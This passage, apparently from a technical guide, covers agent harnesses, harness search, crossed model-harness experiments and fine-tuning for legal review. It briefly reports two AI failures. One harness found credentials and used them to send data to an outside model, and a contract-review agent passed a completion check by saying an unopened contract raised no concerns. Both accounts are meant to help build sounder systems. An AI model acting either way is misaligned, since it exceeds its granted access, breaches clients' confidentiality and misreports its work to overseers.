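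A check helps only if the model can act on it. In the medical study, a reminder to file a missing answer raised Qwen's score on patient histories from 0.42 to 0.51 in the ZeroClaw harness, because Qwen had usually worked out the right answer already. When GPT-OSS-120B got the same kind of reminder in the Hermes harness, it filed four more answers, all wrong. Checks can also keep an agent working after it has finished. In one programming harness, every verification command reset the record that the agent was done, so some runs spent 30 to 60 steps verifying completed work.

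### Stopping rules and permissions

Limits on time, steps and money end runs that are making no progress. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a comparison of programming harnesses by the research institute imec, one or two agents in the Pi harness repeatedly got stuck and produced gibberish until a four-hour limit ended the run. Limits can also stop useful work. By default, ZeroClaw removed the model's tools after about eleven rounds of tool calls, and Wang and colleagues had to raise the limit to 200 before it could do their tasks. An agent needs a warning shortly before it reaches a limit so that it can save its work. SWE-agent submits whatever edits exist when its budget runs out.

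Permissions limit the damage from a wrong action. Osmani gives the example of a rule that blocks a destructive command after an agent has run it once. In law, the more likely harm is disclosure. Wang and colleagues excluded one harness from their study because it had found credentials on the machine and used them to send its work to an outside model. Doing that with a client's data room could seriously breach confidentiality. A cautious set-up gives the agent read-only access to the data room and one folder to write in, limits network access to the approved model, and requires a person's approval before anything goes out. Too many approvals make it impractical to leave an agent unattended, since it has to stop and wait for each one. For the same medical study, the researchers had to approve Codex's browser tools in advance.

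### Two much-quoted gains

Trivedy reports that harness changes raised the score of LangChain's programming agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 52.8% to 66.5%, a gain of about twelve tasks. The model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stayed the same. The team added an exit check, a loop counter, instructions on testing, warnings about time, and a description of the available folders and programs at the start of each run.

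The team also changed how much reasoning the model did at each stage. With the highest setting at every stage, the agent often ran out of time and scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% at one level lower. The final version used the highest level for planning and verification and the lower one in between. Part of the gain may come from a setting that other teams could change without building anything. LangChain used the same 89 tasks to find the failures and measure the improvement, so the gain on new tasks is probably smaller.

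Lee and colleagues open their paper with an even larger figure, that changing the harness can change performance sixfold. They cite Tian and colleagues, who ran Claude Opus 4.5 in several harnesses on their 50 app-development tasks. The model completed six tasks (12%) in Cursor, a commercial programming tool, and one (2%) in the open-source OpenCode. If the task completed in OpenCode was also completed in Cursor, the results differed on only five tasks, too few to reach the 5% significance level. If it was not, the evidence for a difference is even weaker.

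The ratio also comes from the most favourable part of the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did three times as well in its best harness as in its worst, and GLM-4.6 did one and a half times as well. GPT-5.1 did better in OpenCode (6%) than in Cursor (2%). Opus's advantage in Cursor shrinks to 28.1% against 12.0% when measured by individual tests passed, and these tests only check the text of the code changes and never run the app. imec found much smaller differences among three popular harnesses, which solved between 28 and 33 of 64 programming tasks with two models. With one of those models, though, one harness cost half as much as the other two. Harnesses clearly affect results, but a comparison of six tasks with one is too small to support a general multiplier.

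### Letting software improve the harness

Much of this work consists of reading failed runs and trying a change, which a language model can also do. GEPA automates it for prompts. Its user supplies a working system, a set of tasks and a grader that explains its verdicts in words, such as a list of failed rubric criteria. GEPA divides the tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, and then repeats four steps:

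1. It picks an existing version of the prompts and runs it on a few feedback tasks.
2. A language model reads the traces and the grader's comments, and rewrites one prompt.
3. GEPA runs the new version on the same few tasks and discards it if the score has not improved.
4. It scores a surviving version on the validation set and adds it to the pool.

At step 1, GEPA selects from the versions that score highest on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on many. A prompt that solves an unusual problem can therefore contribute to later versions even if its average score isn't the best. On four benchmarks, this gained 12.4 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.1 for always improving the version with the best average.

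Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on six benchmarks, using the small open-weight model Qwen3 8B. The average test score rose from 45.2% to 54.9% with GEPA and to 48.9% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. Reinforcement learning scored higher on one benchmark, the competition mathematics test AIME-2025, with 38% to GEPA's 32%. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points.

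Meta-Harness extends the search from prompts to the harness's code. A programming agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, has access to a folder containing the code, scores and full traces of every earlier version. It works out what went wrong and writes new versions, which a separate program tests before adding the results to the folder. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses. In one experiment, the best harness scored 56.7% on the search tasks when the agent had the full traces, but 41.3% when it had only the code and scores. Giving the agent summaries instead of the traces did not help.

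That experiment included a legal task, predicting the criminal charge in a Chinese case from a list of 215. Lee and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B reached 45% accuracy with the winning harness, compared with 29% with the best earlier design. The winning harness's prompt lists every possible charge, gives the most relevant past case for each charge seen so far, and sets similar cases with different charges side by side. Across this task and two others, in medicine and chemistry, the average rose from 40.9% to 48.6%, although the chemistry score fell slightly.

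On the olympiad problems, the winning harness scored 4.7 points higher on average than no retrieval, while ordinary keyword search scored 3.4 points higher. Lee and colleagues describe all five models in this test as held out, but they had used one of them to choose the harness. The other four gained about 5.1 points on average, so excluding that model does not weaken the result.

A search for a better harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows why developers should change one thing at a time. The starting harness scored 64.4%. The first two new versions each combined a plausible bug fix with new instructions about cleaning up, and scored 58.9% and 57.8%. After comparing them, the agent running the search concluded that the instructions had lowered the scores by leading the model to delete files it still needed. The next four versions also scored below the starting harness. The seventh became the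 best so far. It left the existing code alone and added a description of the machine's folders and software to the first prompt, much as LangChain had done.

### Overfitting to the search tasks

The search is meant to find the harness *h* with the highest expected score $S(h)$ over all of the domain's work. It can only observe the average over its own *n* tasks:

$$\hat{S}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(h),$$

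where $r_i(h)$ is the score of a rollout on task *i*. Choosing the highest $\hat{S}(h)$ therefore also rewards luck, and the bias grows with the number of versions tried. With independent errors, it averages about 2.3 standard errors for 60 equally good harnesses, against 1.5 for ten.

The results of Meta-Harness fit this pattern. Its best classification harness scored 56.7% on the search tasks, while the one chosen for the final test scored 48.6% on that test. Some of the drop may be due to harder test tasks. The lead over the best earlier design was 7.7 points on new examples from the three datasets used in the search, and 2.9 points on nine other datasets. Some of the harness's advantage therefore carried over to other datasets, but a good part of it was specific to those three.

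For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for a harness and to report its score, because splitting such a small set would have weakened the search. Their harness reached 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for the harness it started from, a difference of one or two tasks. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks and argue that overfitting is easier to see in code than in weights. Inspecting the code can reveal a memorised answer, but it cannot show whether a sensible-looking rule raised the score by chance, so developers still need tasks that were not used in the search.

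Searches can also be expensive. Testing sixty harnesses on 50 LAB tasks each would take 3,000 rollouts and cost about $120,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. A firm could search with a cheaper model and then test the best harness on the model it intends to use. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) instead trains a single 8-billion-parameter model both to edit the harness and to do the tasks, and performs about as well as Meta-Harness on the classification tests.

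### Repairing a contract-review agent

Suppose a firm has built a minimal harness for reviews like Crestview's, and the memos it produces keep failing. The developers set some matters aside for a final test and read the traces from the rest. They then fix one failure at a time, rerun those matters after each change, and keep the change if the memos pass a larger share of the criteria.

The first memo describes the risks well but gives no severity ratings. The trace shows that the context contained nothing about ratings, so the developers add the firm's rating scale to the instructions, with a short definition of each level.

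The next memo omits the Pinnacle licence. The agent had searched the data room for "change of control" and opened only the files that matched, but this licence refers to a transfer of voting shares. Adding search terms would help, but the agent could still miss contracts with other unusual wording. The developers instead have the harness create a state file that lists all eight contracts as unread, and they instruct the agent to read each one in full.

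The agent now reads the licence, but the memo still leaves it out. The harness had compacted the history before the agent wrote the memo, and the summary kept only the fact that the agent had reviewed the licences. The developers add an evidence file, in which the agent records the exact words of each relevant clause, with its document and section number. The harness puts this file back into the context before the agent starts the memo.

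In another run, the agent calls "finish" when its memo covers only seven of the eight contracts. The developers add a check that blocks "finish" until the memo mentions every contract on the list. On the rerun, the agent satisfies the check by writing that the eighth contract raises no concerns, although it never opened the file. So the check now also requires a quotation from each contract and searches for it in the source document. Poorly scanned pages can make a genuine quotation fail this test, so after two refusals the harness accepts the memo and marks the contract for a lawyer to read.

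The one remaining failure is that the agent rates the loss of exclusive rights under the Pinnacle clause as a minor risk, even though it reads the clause, copies it correctly into the evidence file and has the rating scale in its context when it writes the memo. The developers could add a rule about exclusive licences, but the agent might then misjudge a different kind of clause in the same way. The harness supplied everything the model needed for this rating, so the model itself is the likelier cause.

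## Finding out whether the model or the harness limits performance

The developers who blame the model for the Pinnacle rating have only one trace as evidence. They could test the idea by running a stronger model in the same harness, and then the original model in a different harness. A crossed experiment extends this test by running every model in every harness on the same tasks. Researchers published several in 2026, with results ranging from undetectable harness effects to a gap of 74 percentage points between harnesses for a single model.

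### Splitting a score into its parts

Wang and colleagues analyse their medical results with a standard decomposition. Let $y_{mhr}$ be the average score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *r*. Then

$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is model *m*'s average score minus $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is harness *h*'s average score minus $\mu$. If the two effects added up, model *m* with harness *h* would average $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the pair's actual average minus that sum, and the run noise $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is the score of run *r* minus the pair's actual average.

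Squaring each part and adding over all the runs measures how much variation it contributes. With *M* models, *H* harnesses and *S* runs of each pair,

$$SS_M = HS\sum_m \alpha_m^2, \quad SS_H = MS\sum_h \beta_h^2, \quad SS_{MH} = S\sum_{m,h}\gamma_{mh}^2, \quad SS_E = \sum_{m,h,r}\varepsilon_{mhr}^2.$$

These add up to the total squared distance of the scores from $\mu$, because each set of effects sums to zero, which makes the cross terms cancel. Dividing each by the total gives its share.

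Suppose models A and B each run once in two harnesses, and ignore run noise.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Model B | 55 | 75 | 65 |
| Average | 47.5 | 62.5 | 55 |

The model effects are −10 and +10, and the harness effects are −7.5 and +7.5. Adding the effects to the mean gives a prediction of 72.5 for model B in harness 2. It scored 75, so the interaction is +2.5 in that cell. In each of the other three cells it is either +2.5 or −2.5. The sums of squares are 4 × 10² = 400 for the model, 4 × 7.5² = 225 for the harness and 4 × 2.5² = 25 for the interaction. The harness and the interaction together explain 250 of 650, or 38% of the variation.

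Adding a weak model C, which scores 5 and 10, raises the model's sum of squares from 400 to 3,408, while the combined sum for the harness and the interaction rises only from 250 to 262.5. Their share of the variation falls to 7%, even though the harnesses are the same and A and B still gain 10 and 20 points from the better one. The share therefore depends on which models and harnesses are in the experiment. For a firm that uses model A, the relevant figure is the 10-point gain, whatever the share.

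### How the choice of models and harnesses changes the share

Published results show the same effect. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 workplace tasks, such as cleaning sales data or checking cases against a policy. Programs graded the finished files and gave partial credit. The paper lists the average score for each model-harness pair, which is enough to calculate the shares for the whole set and for parts of it.

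| Set compared | Model | Harness | Interaction and run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models, seven harnesses | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| The same eight models, without the Nanobot harness | 45% | 5% | 51% |

Gemma resembles model C. It scored between 52 and 60 in every harness while most other models scored in the high sixties, so including it inflates the model's share. Including Qwen lowers that share because it scored 65.1 in a harness called OpenCode and 25.9 in one called Goose. Goose gave models a shell but no separate tool for reading text files. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen tried 69 times to call a tool that Goose did not have, nearly always to read a file, while other models used the shell for this.

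Nanobot was the worst harness for six of the ten models. Without it, the harness's share falls from 28% to about 5%, so most of the apparent effect of harnesses on those eight models came from Nanobot.

The choice of formula matters too. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Binding Constraint Thesis, state it in two ways. In one, the harness and the interaction together outweigh the model. In the other, scores vary more across harnesses for a fixed model than across models for a fixed harness. Wang and colleagues show that the second version counts the interaction on both sides, since the two average variances are

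$$\overline{HV} = \frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{N}, \qquad \overline{MV} = \frac{SS_M + SS_{MH}}{N},$$

where *N* is the number of runs. The third row of the table therefore supports the first version of the thesis, by 69% to 31%, and narrowly contradicts the second, by 69% to 72%.

The ratio of these two variances is as unstable as the shares. It was 7.8 in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with three leading models and three configurations of one harness. In the medical study, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 across the four kinds of task. Restricting that study to three of its five models raised the ratio for patient histories from 0.64 to 1.45.

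### Measuring a harness change against a rerun

The Harness-Bench experiment ran each pair only once, so its interaction column also includes run-to-run noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites ten reruns of unchanged systems on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of 500 software-repair tasks. The scores had standard deviations above 1.5 points. If the Harness-Bench scores are equally noisy, noise would account for the whole harness effect in the last row of the table and about two-thirds of the interaction.

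Liu and Han designed their own study around this problem. They ran seven models in three programming harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a shell. They reran many of the model-harness pairs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically changed the result on 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

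If one harness were better at certain tasks, it should win those tasks again when the test is repeated. Liu and Han looked at tasks on which two harnesses had different results in both of two runs. The same harness won both times on 5 of these 12 tasks. When they compared two models in the same way, the same model won both times on 10 of 15.

A single run can also produce a convincing false result. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 of the easier tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another on the first run. On the second, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap even after correction for multiple comparisons. When the two runs were combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Liu and Han calculate that one run on 445 tasks will detect a true difference of about five points four times out of five. With 45 tasks and this much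 noise, no difference is large enough to detect that reliably.

### Shares of averages and shares of single results

Two of the crossed experiments give estimates of the harness's effect on scores that differ by a factor of forty. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on their 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model explains 58% of the variation in scores, the harness 12%, the interaction between them 12% and run noise 18%. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, and the harness explains 0.3% of the variation.

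Wang and colleagues' percentages are shares of the variation in average scores, while Dan and colleagues' are shares of the variation in single results, each a pass or a fail. Most of the variation in single results has nothing to do with the model or the harness. Task difficulty explains 32%, and 65% is unexplained, mostly because the same system may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The model explains 2.7% and the interaction 0.4%.

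Averaging over the 642 tasks removes the effect of task difficulty and most of the chance variation. The model explains 80% of the variation in average scores, the harness 9% and the interaction between them 11%. Together, the harness and the interaction explain about a fifth, close to the quarter in the medical study.

Most of that fifth comes from one model, Inkling, which passed 91.6% of the tasks in OpenCode and 84.1% in a harness called Pi. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 passed between 95.6% and 97.7% in all three harnesses. Without Inkling, the harness and the interaction account for a larger share of the variation, two-thirds, but the variation is then so small that it may be mostly noise.

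### Why the gaps differ from study to study

Denominators and the spread of models explain only part of the disagreement. In *When Agents Fail*, a study of 52,168 runs on six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues ran four models in four harnesses, four times each, on 45 SWE-bench tasks. By the same arithmetic as above, the harness and its interaction with the model explain 66% of the variation in average scores on those tasks. In Liu and Han's results on their 45 hardest tasks, the figure is only 4%, or 14% without Claude Opus 5.5, by far the strongest model. Both studies ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode, where it passed 22% and 24% of the tasks, so the two sets of tasks seem about equally hard.

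The larger figure comes from a few model-harness pairs that performed badly. Kimi K2.7 passed 49% of the tasks in OpenCode but 11% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness. MiniMax M3 fell from 63% in OpenCode to 31% in Codex CLI. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed between 31% and 36% in all four harnesses, so it passed fewer tasks than MiniMax in OpenCode but more in Codex CLI. In Liu and Han's study, the widest gap between harnesses for any one model on the hard tasks was 14 points.

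A harness's benchmark score depends partly on the adapter that connects it to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a programming harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. The firm would have to build an adapter as well, but the adapter's effect on the score is little evidence of how well the harness is designed.

Differences in tools can confuse a comparison in the same way. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistance that calls for web research and reading files. The harnesses were a simple loop, one that plans before acting, and one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The largest gap was with Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where the three-role harness scored 28 points higher than the simple loop. But the simple loop had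 a web browser and the other two had a search tool, so the gap may have come from the tools. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, and their advantages over the simple loop with Opus were almost the same.

The harness's effect also depends on the type of task. In the medical study, the harness and the interaction explained 40% of the variation on questions about long patient histories, but only 15% on clinical calculations. On LOCA-Bench, a test of planning over long contexts, Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi K2.7 did best in Codex CLI, with 54%, compared with 28% in OpenCode. On SWE-bench, the order was reversed. MiniMax M3's LOCA-Bench score ranged from 13% in Pi to 87% in Codex CLI.

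### Runs that never finish

Researchers also have to decide how to score a run that produces no answer. If they score it as zero, a harness that produces an answer in a fraction $r_h$ of runs, with those answers scoring $q_h$ on average, has an overall score of $r_h q_h$. A low overall score can therefore result from poor answers or missing ones.

In the medical study, harnesses differed mostly in how often they produced an answer. Wang and colleagues compared them on two tasks, calculations and patient histories, with each of the five models. The share of runs with an answer differed by as much as 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, average scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 in eight of the ten comparisons. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the ZeroClaw harness reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs, so a longer limit might have improved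 ZeroClaw's score without any change to the model or the harness.

Even where the grader looks for an answer can change the result. Wang and colleagues found about one answer in six only in the agent's final message, not in the file the task asked for, and graded those answers too. Grading only the files would have lowered one model's scores on patient histories from 0.55–0.71 to 0.20–0.43 and changed the ranking of the harnesses.

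Starace's 28-point gap also depends on how unfinished runs are counted. Anthropic's service returned an error code that the client software could not read, which ended many of the Claude runs in the two planning harnesses. Starace reports a gap of 28 points with these runs left out and 14 points with them counted as failures. The 14-point figure counts a fault outside the harness against it, but the 28-point figure may be too favourable to the harness if the lost runs were on questions that needed difficult web research.

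Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Scores for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. The largest difference was for MiniMax M2.5, which scored 38% in Goose and 46% in OpenCode, a gap of four tasks. Goose's 40-turn limit ended eight of its failed runs, while OpenCode had only a time limit. The turn limit could therefore explain the whole gap.

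A high completion rate does not prove that a harness works. On ClawMark, a test of office work that spans several simulated days, every run of Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI ended normally and produced output that could be graded, but the average score was 12 out of 100. In OpenCode, only 88% of the runs did both, but the average score was 70.

### Differences in cost

Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This figure is probably wrong. Goose's reported total works out at about 13,500 tokens per attempt with Qwen 3.6 Plus, or 750 for each of 18 turns, which is far too few to cover the text that a harness resends every turn. Vats and Golev mention that harnesses count tokens differently, and Goose's counter most likely omits this repeated text. In the Harness-Bench experiment, Goose averaged 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000.

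Liu and Han calculated costs from the providers' prices and found smaller but still substantial differences. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was 8%. A lean harness is not always the cheapest. The instructions and tool descriptions of mini-SWE-agent take up 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Because of the longer history, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens.

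### A harness that helps two models and hurts a third

The same harness can help one model and hurt another. On APEX Agents, a benchmark of professional-services work, moving to Harvey's harness raised Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5% and Claude Fable 5's by 7.7 points, but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2 points.

The average gain is 4.1 points, but each of the three models' results differed from that average by more than three points. In the decomposition, the interaction between model and harness contributes about twice as much variation as the harness effect. A firm already using GPT-5.6 Sol would have lost 4.2 points by adopting the harness with the better average, though that loss may be partly chance, since reruns can move a score by several points. Chance is less likely to explain the 13-point difference between Kimi's gain and Sol's loss. Harvey builds its own legal model on Kimi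 K3, so its engineers may have tuned the harness to that model.

Training can create this kind of dependence. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness scored as much as 29 points lower with another, while the original models' scores varied far less. Replacing the harness after fine-tuning may therefore undo the gains from training.

### Two levers on one hundred legal tasks

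In June 2026, Fireworks and Harvey tried both kinds of change on 100 LAB tasks. The harness change let GLM 5.1, an inexpensive open-weight model, consult Claude Opus 4.7 as an advisor. GLM passed 12 tasks alone and 18 with the advisor, at a cost of $368. Opus alone passed 14 and cost $954. The training change was supervised fine-tuning of another open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, which passed 11 tasks before and 15 afterwards, at a cost of $84.

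| Comparison | Difference in tasks passed | Does it exceed the noise? |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 with and without the advisor | 6 | Only if the advisor version lost none of GLM's 12 passes |
| GLM 5.1 with the advisor, and Opus 4.7 alone | 4 | No |
| Kimi K2.6 before and after fine-tuning | 4 | No |
| GLM 5.1 with the advisor, and fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 | 3 | No |

On a single run of 100 tasks, a net gain of six tasks is significant at the 5% level only if there are no losses, and a smaller gain cannot be significant. Some losses are likely, because reruns usually change some results in both directions. If the advisor version gained seven tasks and lost one, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 7% of the time. Both changes may have produced useful gains, but these results do not establish either gain or show which is larger.

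The cost differences are better evidence. Opus on its own cost 2.6 times as much as GLM with its advisor and 11 times as much as the fine-tuned Kimi. Liu and Han found that the largest cost differences between harnesses recurred on a second run, so ratios of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. A firm therefore has some reason to try the cheaper systems, even though none has a proven advantage in quality.

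The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the harness, because the advisor brings a second, stronger set of weights into the system. The fine-tuning also started from a different model. A cleaner experiment would test one open-weight model in four versions: unchanged, with the advisor, with fine-tuning, and with both. The fourth version would show whether the two gains add up or whether fine-tuning already provides what the advisor would add.

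### Diagnosing one's own system

A firm can find out what limits its own system without testing seven harnesses and ten models. The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort.

1. Run the unchanged system twice on the same tasks and count how many results change. If a share *f* of the *n* results changes, the standard error of the difference between two single runs is about $\sqrt{f/n}$. With 40 matters and 13% of results changing, that is 5.7 points, so a later change has to gain more than 11 points to stand out. The share of criteria passed will usually reveal smaller improvements.

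2. Sort the failed runs by how they ended. Zhang and colleagues suggest that crashes and time-outs point to the tool interface, the time limits or the recovery from errors. Runs that end normally but leave nothing to grade point to the stopping rule or the way the agent submits its work. Both kinds of failure call for work on the harness first, since the missing output may hide a good answer.

3. Check any task that every system fails. When Dan and colleagues reviewed a widely used programming benchmark, they had to repair or discard 480 of its 731 tasks. Often the tests demanded something that the instructions never mentioned. No model or harness can fix that.

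4. For work that is finished but wrong, look at what the context contained at the step where the error occurred. If the necessary fact was missing, the harness is at fault. If it was there, put the fact and the question to the same model in a short prompt, several times. A right answer suggests that the long context got in the way, which a better harness may fix. A wrong answer points to the weights or to an unclear instruction.

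5. Run a small crossed experiment with the current model and a stronger one, in the current harness and a good alternative. Run each of the four pairs at least twice. On 40 matters, this takes 320 rollouts.

6. Change the suspected part alone and test the result on matters that played no role in the diagnosis.

The possible results of the fifth step point to different remedies.

| Result of the crossed experiment | Where to look next |
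|---|---|
| The stronger model does better in both harnesses | The weights |
| The alternative harness does better with both models | The harness |
| One pair does much better or worse than the rest | An incompatibility between that model and that harness |
| No pair differs by more than a rerun | The tasks, the grader or missing information |

Testing in a second harness matters because a strong model can work around a bad harness. Someone who tested Qwen3.8-27B only in Goose would have seen every other model do far better and might have blamed Qwen's weights. But in OpenCode, Qwen scored 65.1 and beat Gemma. It did poorly in Goose because it had no file-reading tool there that it knew how to call.

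Liu and Han's study of one incompatible pair shows why the last step is necessary. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The traces suggested that this was because OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the 73 tasks on which this had happened in any of their OpenCode runs. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the higher limit had no effect, so the explanation remained slightly uncertain, even though it was plausible and its mechanism was visible in the traces.

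For the Pinnacle rating, the developers can go straight to the fourth step, because the clause and the rating scale were both in the context. They give the model only those two texts and ask it ten times for a rating. If it still calls the loss of exclusive rights a minor risk, they ask a stronger general model the same question. If that model gets it right, the firm can switch to it or try to train its current model to make the same judgement. If every general model gets it wrong, the firm's partners may be applying a standard that the rating scale does not spell out. The developers should then ask the partners to write that standard down or, if the partners cannot, collect examples of their ratings.

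## Fine-tuning on examples with low-rank adapters

If the partners cannot write down the standard behind their rating of the Pinnacle clause, a model may still be able to learn it from their past ratings. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on such examples, each pairing an input with its desired output. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by training only an adapter. Both methods require weights that the firm is allowed to change. Since OpenAI withdrew fine-tuning, that mostly means using an open-weight model.

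### When to train and when to retrieve

Fine-tuning is suited to failures that persist even when the context contains all the facts. The model may keep using the wrong format or style, weigh risks differently from the partners, or misuse a convention that appears in no public text. Training can also save time, because a model that has learned a convention doesn't need pages of instructions about it. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), small models trained to plan tool use without seeing the tool descriptions did better than models that had the descriptions but not the training.

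Retrieval works well for facts, especially facts that change. A firm can replace an outdated playbook in its document store in seconds, but a rule learned in training stays in the weights until someone retrains the model. Retrieval also gives a lawyer a passage to check. However, *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out that a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it.

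Fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts. In *RING* (2026), Qwen3-8B correctly answered 6.8% of English questions about 2025 news before training, 21.4% after training with LoRA, and 26.9% after full fine-tuning, which updates every weight.

In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared training and retrieval as ways to answer four-option questions about events of 2024. Three older models with about 7 billion parameters scored 28–33% unaided, 32–39% after training on the raw articles, and 65–75% with retrieval. Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers scored highest, at 81–88%. But the fine-tuned models may partly have learned what a correct option looks like, because their training questions came from the same articles as the test questions and they had a special output layer that only chose among the options.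 The test may also understate the value of training on raw text, because the adapters covered only some of the attention matrices and used a low learning rate, both of which tend to make LoRA less effective.

The software company C3 AI reports a case in which training worked but retrieval failed. Its developers write in a proprietary language, the C3 AI Type System, which is absent from the training data of general models. *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models* (Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal benchmark of 97 tasks. In each task, a model completes an empty function and unit tests check the result.

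| System | Tasks passed | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with one documentation search | 11% | 1–2 seconds |
| The same models as agents with tools | 60–61% | about 2 minutes |
| Narwhal, C3 AI's own 27-billion-parameter model | 74% | under 1 second |

This is a vendor's account of its own product on its own test. The gap between 74% and 60% is about 14 tasks. That is probably not chance, since it is twice the standard error even if the two systems had faced separate samples. The cause is less clear, because Delgoshaie and colleagues give no score for the 27-billion-parameter model before training. If the 97 functions came from C3 AI's own code, the training text may also have contained their solutions, and the account mentions no step to remove them.

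Narwhal was also trained with continued pre-training and reinforcement learning, so it is better evidence for changing the weights in general than for using adapters. The speed difference is the most convincing part of that evidence. A programmer waiting for a code suggestion can't use an answer that takes two minutes, but a firm whose agent spends half an hour on a memo gains little from saving two minutes.

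### What supervised fine-tuning optimises

Each training example pairs an input *x*, such as a clause and the rating scale, with a desired output *y* made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the trained weights and $|y|$ is the number of output tokens. At each output position, the loss uses the probability that the model assigns to the desired token, given the input and the desired tokens before it. Input tokens supply context but do not count towards the loss, because otherwise the model would also learn to write contracts and instructions.

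Suppose the partners rated the Pinnacle clause "high" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.1. The loss on this token is −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. If the probability reaches 0.7, the loss falls to 0.36. The push on each token is proportional to one minus its probability, so tokens the model already predicts well have little effect on training.

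### Where the examples come from

A firm's finished work is the obvious source of examples. Forty past matters, each with eight contracts and three rated clauses per contract, would yield 960 examples. As with LAB's tasks, the developers should keep all the examples from one matter together, in either the training set or the test set.

Software can also generate examples. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) used datasets from four customers of Baseten, a company that trains and serves models. For each customer, a model drafted an output, an evaluator built with the customer's experts graded it and explained its faults, and the model revised the draft until it passed. This removes contradictory answers from the data, but a model trained on these examples has learned to satisfy one evaluator, so its developers also need a different test.

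In distillation, a stronger model supplies the answers. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes an adapter for Qwen3-8B trained on 200,000 financial headlines, with labels and reasoning from Qwen3-32B. Distillation is much cheaper than expert labelling, but the smaller model also learns the larger one's mistakes, so it would not help with the Pinnacle rating if every general model gets that wrong.

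Distilling from a closed model may also breach the provider's terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have long restricted customers from using output to develop competing models. It is arguable whether an adapter that rates contract clauses competes with a general model, so a firm should have the current terms checked before it starts. An open-weight teacher can be simpler, as with Qwen3, whose Apache 2.0 licence has no such restriction.

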